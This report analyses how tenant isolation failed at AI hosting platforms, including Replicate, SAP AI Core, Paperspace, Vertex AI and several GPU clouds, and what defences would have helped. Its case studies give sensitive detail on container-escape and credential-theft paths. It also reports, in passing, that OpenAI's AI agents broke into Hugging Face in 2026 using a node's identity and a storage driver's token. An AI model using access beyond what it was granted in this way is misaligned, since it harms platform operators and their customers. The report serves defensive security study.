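Both changes protected the path to the queue, and they were probably the most a company could do in a day. But many customers still shared a single queue, and anyone with its password could read it.

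### The second way in

Ben-Sasson and Riancho described the second break on 6 August 2025, in the Black Hat talk that Wiz lists as *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025). They again started with a malicious Cog container, but this time they escaped from it using a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that made the host's files appear inside the container. Wiz says it found the flaw in September 2024, about eight months after it first reported to Replicate. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the image that the toolkit ran, and Replicate lets every customer supply one.

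The escape at first gave only read access to the node's files, according to Wiz's account of the flaw. Running programs on the host required a further step, but read access was enough for the attack on Replicate. Ben-Sasson and Riancho began with the folder where Linux describes each running process, often including the settings it started with. They found the password to the central Redis database there.

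The earlier fixes did not stop the researchers, who now had the password they had lacked when they first tried to log in directly. Encryption did not keep them out because they could use the password to open their own encrypted connection. They also did not need to forge packets, so it made no difference that model containers had lost some of their network privileges.

The potential damage was much the same as before, and it extended to requests for both public and private models.

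One difference is that Replicate's security staff appear to have noticed the intrusion. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a related talk given that summer, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) compared what happened when they used the NVIDIA flaw at three cloud providers. At one of them, their lateral movement "triggered blue teamers", the staff who defend a network against intruders. The abstract does not name the provider, but a short summary of the talk says that it was Replicate and that the exposure of data there was limited. The summary is weak evidence, though the Black Hat slides also mention a "plot twist" at the end of the Replicate case, which would be consistent with the intrusion being detected.

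Detection of this kind can shorten an intrusion and show a company which passwords to replace, but it does not undo the access. If lateral movement triggered the alarm, the researchers had already left their container by then. An attacker who reaches a queue of prompts can copy many of them before anyone responds.

### Why both attacks ended at the same queue

The two attacks had little in common until the last step. The first depended on choices Replicate had made: granting extra network privileges, leaving the connection unencrypted, and running a customer's code in the same pod as its own software. The second began with a bug in another company's product, which Replicate could not have fixed itself. Fixing the flaws behind one attack would have given a team no reason to look for the other.

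At Replicate, the first weakness had nearly the same consequences as an escape to the node, because the neighbouring container and the node both had a login to the whole queue. On its own, the first weakness might have seemed much less serious, since it let a container listen to and impersonate just one neighbour.

A container that serves one model needs access only to that model's requests. If the neighbouring container's login had been limited to those, the researchers would have seen only requests to their own malicious model in the first attack. The second attack would still have been serious, because an intruder who can read a node's files may reach every customer whose model is running there, but it would have exposed only the customers on that machine. Hugging Face had a similar problem with its internal registry, where a build that needed to store one image could overwrite everyone's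 images.

In a recorded talk from the SecTor security conference, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) also attribute differences in damage to how each service was built rather than to the flaw. The three providers they discuss all faced the same NVIDIA flaw but suffered very different damage. At Replicate, by contrast, the flaws differed, while the architecture and the damage stayed much the same.

The same company's researchers carried out both attacks on Replicate, and by the second they knew that a central queue existed and was worth looking for, so the attacks were not fully independent tests. Another intruder might have taken longer to understand what the password opened. Still, passwords are among the first things an intruder looks for on a new machine, and any intruder would have noticed a login to a central database.

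Replicate became part of the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare on 1 December 2025. When Cloudflare (2025) announced the deal, it said it would integrate Replicate's platform into its own, so the arrangement that the researchers broke twice may not remain in place.

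## Did other hosting platforms fail in the same way?

Since 2024, researchers have broken the separation between customers at several other hosts, mostly by the method that worked at Hugging Face and Replicate. They usually opened an ordinary account, ran the kind of code the platform was built to run, and explored what that code could reach. Their access ranged from the names of other customers' machines to the keys for customers' accounts at other cloud companies.

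### SAP AI Core

SAP, the business-software company, sells AI Core, a service for training and running models on a customer's business data. To fetch that data, AI Core stores the customer's credentials for other clouds and databases. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers accessed those credentials in early 2024.

They signed up as customers and submitted a workflow file, and SAP's platform started a pod containing their code. SAP had restricted the pod quite carefully. An admission controller, the part of Kubernetes that checks requests for new pods, blocked them from running the pod as root. A helper container running Istio, a program that controls traffic between services, blocked the pod from reaching most of the internal network.

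The controller blocked the root account but allowed every other account number, including Istio's own. Istio's traffic rules exempt Istio itself, so they did not apply to code the researchers ran under that number. The controller also let the researchers share a list of processes with the helper container, from which they took a token for Istio's central server and learned the layout of the internal network.

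On that network they found services that trusted anyone who could connect:

- a log server that returned its complete settings, including AWS keys for a large store of logs
- six shared file systems holding customers' code and training data, in folders labelled by customer number
- Tiller, a server that installs software on a Kubernetes cluster and by default requires no credentials

Tiller was the most serious weakness. Through it, the researchers obtained passwords that let them overwrite container images and build files in SAP's internal stores. They also used it to install a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. As administrators, they retrieved their own test account's AWS, database and image-store credentials in plain text, and could have retrieved other customers' credentials in the same way.

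SAP had relied on a closed network, as Anyscale tells Ray's users to do, but a hosting platform runs untrusted code inside that network. Wiz names the ability to run malicious models as the root cause, which is an odd diagnosis because the service exists to run customers' code. Wiz more usefully concludes that making the internal services harder to get into could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

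The repair took almost four months. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets by 16 February. On 28 February, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new vulnerabilities, and SAP fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by 15 May. Wiz states that no customer data was compromised. The researchers had listed files in other customers' folders, so Wiz presumably means that they did not open them.

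### Two flaws in NVIDIA's container software

SAP's choices caused most of what went wrong on its platform. At other hosts, the attack began with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which nearly all of them install to give containers the driver files they need to use a GPU. The toolkit adds a step, called a hook, to each container's startup. The hook runs on the host with the host's privileges, after the container's files are in place but before many of its restrictions are. A privileged program therefore handles files that an untrusted user has arranged.

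In CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the toolkit made a safety check too early. Before mounting a set of library files, it checked that every path on its list led somewhere inside the container. It then mounted the files one after another, and each mount could change the file system. An attacker could therefore prepare an image in which the first mount changed where a later, already approved path led, so that the toolkit mounted the host's files inside the container. Those files were read-only, but Wiz found that the container could also contact the host's service for starting containers and use it to take over the machine.

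In CVE-2025-23266, a hook accepted settings it should have ignored. Linux programs start with a list of named settings called environment variables, some of which affect what code the program loads. The hook inherited the variables written into the customer's image, so whoever built the image could load their own code into a process with root rights on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the researchers submitted the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, on 17 May 2025, and that NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. Wiz traces it to a "subtle misconfiguration" in the toolkit, but the mistake was in NVIDIA's code, not in how operators had configured the affected machines.

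A single mistake affected so many companies because the toolkit is widely used. An attacker only needs to choose the image that the toolkit starts, and a platform that runs customers' containers lets anyone with an account do this. Wiz found several cloud providers vulnerable to the 2024 flaw, and at some of them it could take over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants. gVisor, the substitute kernel that Kubernetes recommends for untrusted code, did not stop the host's files from appearing in the container, though the last step to full control was harder on some systems. The 2024 flaw did not affect operators who attached GPUs through the newer Container Device Interface, which skips the faulty code.

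Other platforms were not fully protected even if they updated promptly. In *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told users on 3 October 2024 to install NVIDIA's update, but the update fixed only part of the problem. According to Wiz, NVIDIA's security team noticed this. Trend Micro, another security company, reached the same conclusion in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The remaining flaw received a separate number, CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both flaws.

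Wiz also points out that internet exposure is irrelevant to the 2025 flaw, because the malicious code is in the container image. An organization that patches its internet-facing machines first could therefore leave its GPU servers until last.

### DigitalOcean Paperspace

Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the 2024 flaw at Replicate to find the password for the central queue. They also used it at Paperspace, a service from the cloud company DigitalOcean for running code on rented GPUs. There they ran a malicious container, escaped to the node's file system and searched it for Kubernetes credentials.

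The credentials the researchers found worked for a cluster of 727 nodes. The researchers used them to look up a pod, apparently one of their own, and retrieve the secret it used to log in to a private registry of container images. They concluded that an attacker could have taken other customers' models, source code and secrets.

A machine at Paperspace had credentials that gave access to far more than that machine, with no obvious need for them. Kubernetes normally gives a node much less access, which is why a node's identity alone did not give OpenAI's agents the cluster's secrets at Hugging Face. The researchers worked with DigitalOcean and NVIDIA on fixes. NVIDIA's update blocked the escape, but only DigitalOcean could limit what the credentials allowed.

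### Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models, puts customers' jobs in separate projects that Google manages and links to the customers' own projects. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two ways a job could access more than it should.

They began with a custom training job, which runs code the customer supplies. Google ran the job under an identity that by default could read and write all the storage in the customer's project and read every table in its data warehouse. An employee who had permission only to create such jobs could therefore read data that the company had barred them from reading.

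The researchers then deployed a model they had altered to open a reverse shell. The model ran under an identity whose permissions were mostly read-only but still let the researchers download every other model deployed in the project. The researchers also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which are the extra weights a model gains from training on a company's own data. Google had greyed out the export button for these models in its web console, but the identity's permissions still allowed the copying.

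This weakness was serious but did not involve cross-tenant access, because the models the researchers took all came from their own test project. To use the weakness against a company, an attacker would have to persuade someone there to deploy a poisoned model from a public site. The researchers also downloaded restricted images from Google's internal stores, but they couldn't tell how far that access extended. Google has fixed both problems.

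Two later flaws in Vertex AI did let attackers cross from one customer to another. Vulners' *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Experiments leads to RCE and Model Theft* describes one of them, CVE-2026-2473. Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for recording training runs, used predictable names for storage buckets, the containers in which cloud customers keep files. No two customers on Google's cloud can have buckets with the same name, so an attacker who predicted a name could create the bucket before the victim did. The attacker could then steal or poison the victim's models and run code in the victim's environment.

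Expert Insights' *Google Vertex AI Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Models And Run Malicious Code* (June 2026) reported a flaw that Ori Hadad of Palo Alto Networks had found in Vertex AI's Python library. The flaw let an attacker hijack another organization's model upload and run code in its cloud. The attack required neither access to the victim's project nor a mistake by the victim. Google has fixed this flaw too.

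### GPU clouds in 2026

Companies that mainly rent out GPUs, often called neoclouds, now supply OpenAI, Google and many smaller customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 such providers and 32 clusters between April and July 2026. It is the broadest study of the subject and does not depend on Wiz. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds.

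In the worst case, Nanos and colleagues ran code in another tenant's environment, using a second account of their own as the target. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but placed several tenants on the same nodes. The cluster's software was more than two years old, no network policy blocked traffic by default, and the kubelet, the agent that manages each node, was reachable at a public address. They saw three possible attacks and built one in an afternoon.

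One of the neighbours on that cluster sold access to language models to the public. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and might have changed the answers. Many programmers let AI agents run commands from a model's answer without asking for approval, so a changed answer could have put the intruder's code on their machines. The cluster's provider took a few months to fix it, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

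The maker of vCluster responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had configured the software against its documentation, and Nanos and colleagues agree. But sharing nodes is one of vCluster's standard, named arrangements, so its maker, like Ray's, relied on operators to read the warnings.

Another provider had a shared dashboard that was meant to show customers data only from their own machines, but the key behind it could read every customer's measurements and logs. Nanos and colleagues used the key to look at records from banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. The records mostly contained details such as GPU usage and project names, which are less damaging to expose than models or prompts but should still have been private.

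Two other providers had set the wrong keys on InfiniBand, the fast network that connects GPU servers. Each tenant's machines should belong to a closed partition. At one provider, the default partition was still active, and the researchers could see 532 machine names and endpoints, including those of other customers. At the other, the researchers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four rented machines could not reach one another. That provider said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry.

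Nanos and colleagues also found a dangerous default in NVIDIA's BlueField network cards. Each card contains a small computer, which many providers use to enforce the traffic rules between tenants. By default, the card accepts commands from whoever administers the server, which on a rented server is usually the tenant. A tenant might then tamper with the card that is supposed to restrict their traffic. Wiping the server's disk does not wipe the card, so the tampering could affect the next customer. The researchers found the path to the card open on at least one host but do not describe using it.

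The 2025 toolkit flaw could still be exploited at several providers, up to a year after NVIDIA fixed it. The test container escaped with root privileges, but only into a virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show whether it would have stopped an attacker.

Virtual machines can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a new flaw that worked in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web-hosting company, though researchers ran code on the host only in the laboratory. Cloudflare (2026), which had bought Replicate in December 2025, disclosed in September that its general container service could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Neither service is mainly for machine learning, but both run strangers' code, as model hosts do.

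### What caused the failures?

The table groups the machine-learning cases by cause. One column lists the first barrier that failed, and another lists what let the attacker reach further. The table omits the May 2024 theft of secrets from Hugging Face Spaces because nobody has established how the intruder got in.

| Case | Why the first barrier failed | Why the attacker could reach further |
|---|---|---|
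| Hugging Face inference, 2024 | Insecure default: pods could use the metadata service | Design decision: the cluster accepted a node's AWS identity |
| Hugging Face builds, 2024 | Misconfiguration: any build could overwrite any image | The same setting |
| Replicate's internal network, 2024 | Misconfiguration: extra network privileges, no encryption | Design decision: one queue for many customers |
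| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Misconfiguration: gaps in the rules for new pods | Insecure default: internal services without authentication |
| Vertex AI (ModeLeak), 2024 | Insecure default: excessive permissions | The same permissions, within one customer's project |
| Replicate container escape | New software flaw | Design decision: one queue for many customers |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace | New software flaw | Misconfiguration: cluster-wide credentials on a node |
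| Vertex AI bucket names, 2026 | New software flaw | The same flaw |
| Vertex AI model uploads, 2026 | New software flaw | The same flaw |
| Hugging Face datasets, 2026 | New software flaws | Misconfiguration: open metadata service, excessive permissions |
| GPU cloud with shared nodes, 2026 | Misconfiguration and outdated software | Misconfiguration: no default network policy, public kubelets |
| GPU cloud with shared monitoring, 2026 | Misconfiguration: a key with access to every tenant | Design decision: separation only in the display |
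| GPU clouds with wrong InfiniBand keys, 2026 | Misconfiguration | The same setting |
| GPU cloud with an open BlueField card, 2026 | Insecure default | Not tested |
| GPU clouds with the 2025 toolkit flaw, 2026 | Known flaw, fix not installed | Not tested |

Misconfiguration caused the first failure in six of the table's fifteen rows, more than any other cause, but a new flaw caused it in five. The table therefore only partly supports what people who work on these systems often say, that the usual cause is misconfiguration rather than new exploits.

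Even that count overstates the support for the claim. The last five rows come from Nanos and colleagues, who write that they developed nothing novel. But they also chose to publish only findings based on weaknesses that were already public, so their article could not have included a new flaw. In five of the other ten rows, new flaws made the isolation failure possible.

The claim fits the cases in the right-hand column much better. Among those ten rows, only the two Vertex AI flaws of 2026 were enough to get the attacker to another customer. In the other three cases that began with a new flaw, attackers used an exploit to escape the container or enter the server, then gained most of their further access through an overly powerful credential. The credential was a queue password at Replicate, a login for the whole cluster at Paperspace, and a storage driver's rights at Hugging Face. NVIDIA's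 patch would have stopped the escapes at Replicate and Paperspace, but anyone who found another way out could still have used the same credentials.

Several of these labels are debatable. A company that runs Ray did not write it, so you can usually tell whether the developer or the operator made the mistake. A hosting platform writes much of its own system, which makes the two harder to tell apart. SAP's rules for new pods could count as settings that SAP got wrong or as a flaw in its product, and Wiz called the gaps a bug. Counting them as a new flaw would bring that category to six of the ten cases. The predictable bucket names could count as a design decision, since someone chose the naming scheme and it worked as intended.

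By the time Nanos and colleagues tested for the 2025 toolkit flaw, it no longer fit any of the four causes. In July 2025 it was a new software flaw, and a provider could do little about it. A year later the fix was freely available, and a provider that still had the flaw had failed at maintenance. Some people would call that misconfiguration, and counting it that way would make misconfiguration's share a good deal larger.

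### How much can so few cases show?

The fifteen rows are a small, non-random sample. Five come from SemiAnalysis, and Wiz's researchers supplied six of the other ten. They went looking for this kind of failure on the theory that AI services were especially prone to it, and their employer sells cloud security. Palo Alto Networks, which recommends its own product at the end of *ModeLeak*, has a similar interest. SemiAnalysis does not sell a security product in that article, but it was promoting its forthcoming ratings.

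This affects which findings get published, but it doesn't make them false, and the affected companies confirmed many of them. A researcher who spends a month testing a well-built platform and finds no way to break it has little to publish, so the record contains almost no sound designs to compare with the failures. Readers therefore can't use it to work out what proportion of hosts would withstand such an attack. Even Nanos and colleagues, who tested 25 providers, mostly describe what they found at one or two.

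After SemiAnalysis published an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or reword a sentence about other customers' machines being visible, saying it could harm the brand. SemiAnalysis refused. Other researchers may have agreed to such requests, and those cases would also be missing from the public record.

There is little evidence that criminals use these paths. Almost all the attackers in the table were researchers. The exception was OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

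In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz count at least nine companies that disclosed intrusions in October 2026, including the model host Fireworks AI and the training platform Lightning AI. The intruders searched for customers' stored secrets, especially keys that give access to AI models. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys to one of these breaches. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the theft and later used one to make about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours at the owner's expense. Another of the nine companies, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

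Most of these intruders do not seem to have started with an uploaded model or container. Fireworks, Lightning and Zeabur blame stolen credentials. The incident at Railway, which hosts applications, is the closest to the cases in the table. Railway believes its intruders gained higher privileges in its build infrastructure. Wiz had reached other customers' images at Hugging Face from the same part of that platform. Railway's report is preliminary, and Read and McCarthy caution that most of the October incidents are still under analysis.

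## Which measures would have stopped these attacks?

The attackers who took over Ray clusters scanned the internet for servers that accepted work from anyone, so one working access check on a server would have stopped most of them. The researchers who attacked hosting platforms, however, looked for another way in when something blocked them. A platform therefore needs several barriers and also has to limit what an intruder gains by passing each one.

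### Credentials from the first start

Requiring a password or token from the moment a server starts would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns and TeamPCP's attacks on Ray. The best evidence for this measure comes from Jupyter, which requires a token by default. Only about 1% of reachable Jupyter servers were open to attack. The comparison is rough because different people run Ray and Jupyter, but this is the only measure here with data from thousands of ordinary operators.

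One reason for reluctance is that every node and every user's computer needs the token. On Kubernetes, KubeRay can automate much of the distribution. According to Ray's guide for KubeRay users, from KubeRay 1.6.0 an operator only has to turn on an authentication option in the cluster's description, and KubeRay then generates a random token and passes it to every Ray container as an environment variable. With older versions, the operator has to store the token as a Kubernetes secret and set the variables by hand.

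KubeRay's option distributes the token inside the cluster, but users still have to fetch it for their own computers. The option is opt-in, so it doesn't protect operators who don't know about the problem. A malicious job can probably also read the token from its container's environment.

Ray can instead check each user's own Kubernetes credentials. In Ray's guide to this option, an administrator gives each person a role that names the clusters they may use. When someone leaves, the administrator deletes one entry, but the person may keep access for up to five minutes because Ray caches recently checked tokens.

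This option also adds a risk, because Ray's containers need their own Kubernetes identity to ask Kubernetes to check other people's tokens. Replicate's model containers had no such identity, which helped limit what Wiz's researchers could do. The identity in Ray's example has few permissions, but if an operator later adds more, every job on the cluster gets them.

### A closed network around the interface

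A dashboard that listens only on localhost is invisible to internet scanners, so this setting would also have stopped the ShadowRay campaigns. It would not have stopped the attack through a developer's browser, and it is awkward on a real cluster, where users work on other machines.

Ray's guides use a tunnel to avoid this. The user's computer connects to the dashboard through the Kubernetes control plane, which checks the user's credentials. Port 8265 can stay closed to the internet, but every user needs the tools and permissions to open a tunnel. While the tunnel is open, the dashboard is available on the user's localhost, which the browser attack targets. The tunnel therefore works best with a recent version of Ray and with the token turned on.

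Another option is an authenticating proxy, a server that sits in front of the dashboard, checks each visitor's login against the company's existing accounts and forwards only approved requests. Ray's security page recommends such proxies, strict network controls or both. A proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it, so network rules also have to close the ports that Ray's components use to communicate. The components send each other Python objects in a form of pickle, and anyone who can reach those ports can run code without touching the dashboard.

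Red Hat combines these measures in what it calls a controlled network environment, part of its machine-learning platform OpenShift AI. Red Hat writes that version 3.0 applies three protections to every Ray cluster:

- A network policy limits traffic to the cluster itself and blocks other pods.
- The cluster's components use mutual TLS, in which each side proves its identity with a certificate and both encrypt what they send.
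- Users open the dashboard through the platform's normal login.

A scanner looking for open dashboards would reach a login page. The PCPJack worm, which searches a victim's internal network for Ray, could not submit a job from an infected neighboring pod. The protections apply automatically, so they also cover users who know nothing about Ray's security model. Red Hat is describing its own product and reports no tests against attackers, but the mechanisms are all standard and well understood.

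Red Hat issues and renews the certificates with cert-manager, another privileged program. Trinh and Nguyen had warned about its broad rights over pods. Cert-manager creates pods for one method of proving control of a domain name, so they recommend removing that right and proving control through DNS records instead. A cluster that issues certificates only for its own internal traffic probably doesn't need the right.

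All these measures put a boundary around a Ray cluster, but none separates the users inside it. According to Ray's documentation, Ray does not isolate their jobs from each other either. Two teams with confidential data on one cluster would therefore have no protection from each other, even with Red Hat's controls.

### Blocking the metadata service

Wiz's researchers in 2024 and OpenAI's agents in 2026 both took on the identity of a node at Hugging Face by requesting the node's credentials from the instance metadata service. On AWS, an operator can prevent this with a setting called the hop limit.

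Every packet on a network carries a counter. Each machine that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The counter on the packet with the session token starts at the hop limit, which can be from 1 to 64 according to AWS's *Configuring instance metadata options*. With a limit of 1, the node discards the packet instead of forwarding it to a container with its own network.

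The limit helps only if the operator has turned off the older version of the service, which does not use a session token. The limit blocks containers that use Docker's default network, as Frichette explains on the site Hacking the Cloud. It does not block a container that shares the node's own network, because that container is no further from the service than any other program on the node.

AWS's advice on the setting is inconsistent. Its *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends a limit of 2 for machines that will run containers, which lets the containers reach the metadata service. But Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) quotes AWS's warning to users of its ECS container service that containers on a shared machine may reach one another's credentials, and that customers should block them from the metadata service. AWS strengthened that warning after a researcher published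 an attack of this kind. An administrator who follows the advice for new instances could therefore create the weakness that the ECS warning describes.

According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, changing the account-wide default also does not affect existing machines, so an operator has to change or replace those separately. The March 2026 blog post *AWS EKS vulnerability* showed that a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service could still get its node's credentials. Nodes commonly have permission to download container images and read stored settings. If a company names its secrets predictably, an intruder may be able to read them without permission to list them.

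A limit of 1 would almost certainly have stopped Wiz's attack through Hugging Face's Inference API, because every later step that Wiz published depended on the node's identity. It is less likely to have stopped the 2026 intrusion, because the agents had already read production credentials from the dataset server's files and might have found another route. Hugging Face adopted the limit after that intrusion.

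Operators hesitate to block access to the metadata service because doing so can break legitimate programs. Some Kubernetes add-ons depend on the service, and Trinh and Nguyen cite the infrastructure tool Terraform as another example. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, AI pods also have good reasons to call the equivalent service. Microsoft points out that a call from a compromised pod therefore looks routine in the logs, which makes monitoring a poor substitute for blocking.

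Workload identity is a better substitute. It gives each pod its own cloud credentials with only the permissions it needs, so the pod doesn't need the node's credentials. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the company adopted workload identity where it had not used it before. The main task is finding every program that relies on the node's credentials before blocking access to them.

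Trinh and Nguyen also recommend putting untrusted work on separate nodes, away from privileged pods. This is sensible, but some privileged pods, such as storage drivers, are hard to move because they usually run on every node that needs disks. OpenAI's agents used a storage driver's token, and reducing that driver's rights would have helped more than moving the dataset server.

### Credentials that open less

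At Replicate, a login limited to one model's requests would have made both attacks much less serious. Redis can restrict a login to entries whose names match a pattern, but Replicate would have needed a separate queue for each customer, many more passwords, and a scheduler that watched all the queues. Alternatively, Replicate could have put a small service in front of one shared queue to give each container only its own requests, though that service would then hold the login for the whole queue.

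Hugging Face's registry also needed tighter access controls. Each build needs to store only one image, so the platform can give it a short-lived credential that allows it to write that image and nothing else. Separate registries for each customer would be stricter but more expensive, because images for GPU work are often many gigabytes and a shared registry stores only one copy of the parts they have in common.

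The evidence for isolating builds as strictly as running applications is unusually good. Wiz's researchers tried attacking from both on the same platform and could reach other customers' images only from the build.

After that research, Wiz and Hugging Face jointly suggested strong access controls, regular monitoring and secure registries, as TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports. This advice is sound but too general for an engineer to know which permission to remove. Hugging Face's changes in 2026 were more specific. The connector credential gave administrator rights on several clusters because of what noze calls a provisioning error. According to ZenML, each cluster now has its own credential.

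Encrypting internal connections and removing unneeded network privileges are among the easiest measures to adopt. Replicate did both within a day, and removing privileges that models never use should break very little. Either change would have stopped Wiz's first attack on Replicate. Wiz's second attack took a different route, so it did not test these fixes.

### PEACH, applied to Replicate

Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* draws on the company's experience to set out a method for reviewing platforms with many tenants. For each interface that customers can use, the reviewer asks how complex it is, whether tenants share it or each have a copy, and what kind of barrier separates the tenants. The reviewer then judges how well the platform has built that barrier, using five criteria whose initials spell PEACH. The table applies these criteria to Replicate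 as it was before the first attack.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Replicate in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Minimal permissions for tenants and hosts | Gap: model containers could capture and forge packets, although their pod was unprivileged |
| Encryption | A unique key for each tenant's data | Gap: prompts travelled to and from the queue unencrypted |
| Authentication | A unique, validated key for each tenant's connection to the control plane | Gap: one container's login opened a queue that served many customers |
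| Connectivity | No unnecessary connections between machines or services | Gap: the model shared a network with the platform's own container |
| Hygiene | No stray keys within a tenant's reach | No gap found: the researchers could not find the password in their pod |

Wiz's encryption criterion requires more than the encrypted connections that Replicate introduced. If each customer's data had been encrypted with a separate key, the password stolen in the second attack would have given access only to unreadable queue entries, provided the keys were not on the same node.

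Wiz's worked example for PEACH is ChaosDB, the Cosmos DB failure that Wiz itself discovered, and it shows a gap under all five criteria. But gaps are easy to find after an attack has been published. Applying PEACH to known attacks does not show that it would have led a reviewer to the weaknesses beforehand, so the method is still only a recommendation. Its most useful idea is that complex interfaces need stronger barriers. Wiz concludes that Cosmos DB's design could have been good enough for a simple interface but was unsuitable for one as complex as Jupyter. A service that runs any container a customer uploads has an interface at least as complex.

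### Sharing less of the kernel

A program in an ordinary container calls the host's kernel directly whenever it opens a file, starts a process or uses the network. Linux offers hundreds of these system calls, and a flaw in one of them may let the program escape the container. gVisor provides a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary process, handles most calls itself and makes a much smaller range of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor and then find a second flaw in the host.

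Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, give each container its own complete kernel. Amazon's Firecracker, for example, leaves out most of the virtual hardware of an ordinary virtual machine, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less code to probe.

gVisor adds time to each system call, so it slows programs that open thousands of small files, as data preparation and image builds often do. A model that spends most of its time on GPU arithmetic makes fewer calls, so it slows down less. A virtual machine adds start-up time and needs memory for its own kernel.

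GPUs weaken both kinds of sandbox. A program under gVisor still has to use NVIDIA's driver, so gVisor checks the program's requests and passes them to the driver on the host. The program may still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver. A virtual machine usually gets a whole GPU, which no other tenant can then use. Some GPUs can be divided into hardware partitions, but a large model may need several whole GPUs.

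Stronger kernel barriers such as gVisor would have helped in fewer of the documented attacks than their reputation suggests. gVisor did not stop the 2024 NVIDIA flaw from exposing the host's files, because the flawed toolkit ran outside the sandbox. A stronger kernel barrier would not have mattered in Wiz's first attack on Replicate either, because that attack used the network inside a pod.

A virtual machine for each tenant could have contained the escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean Paperspace. Cloud nodes are usually virtual machines already, but this does not protect tenants from each other when their containers share a node. Even with separate virtual machines, an intruder could have reached every customer's prompts without breaking the hypervisor if each machine had held the password to Replicate's shared queue. SemiAnalysis's test escape at GPU clouds ended inside a virtual machine,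 but the testers did not try to break out of it.

### What unshared machines cost

The strongest separation is to give each tenant its own machines, or even its own cluster, as Ray's documentation recommends for work that needs isolating. The main objection is cost. At the late-2025 price of an A100, a customer whose private model is busy for one hour a day would use $3 to $4 of computing, but reserving the GPU all day would cost $72 to $96. Platforms avoid most of that waste by letting one GPU serve different customers in turn.

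A platform can share machines more safely by giving each one to a single customer at a time and rebuilding it before the next customer arrives. This prevents two customers' code from running side by side, but it adds delay because the machine has to restart and load a model that may be tens of gigabytes. The rebuild also has to cover every part that keeps data, including network cards with their own small computers.

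Hosts can sell some customers dedicated machines, but those customers may still share a registry, a queue or a monitoring system with everyone else. Restricting each customer's credentials on these shared systems costs far less than buying more GPUs.
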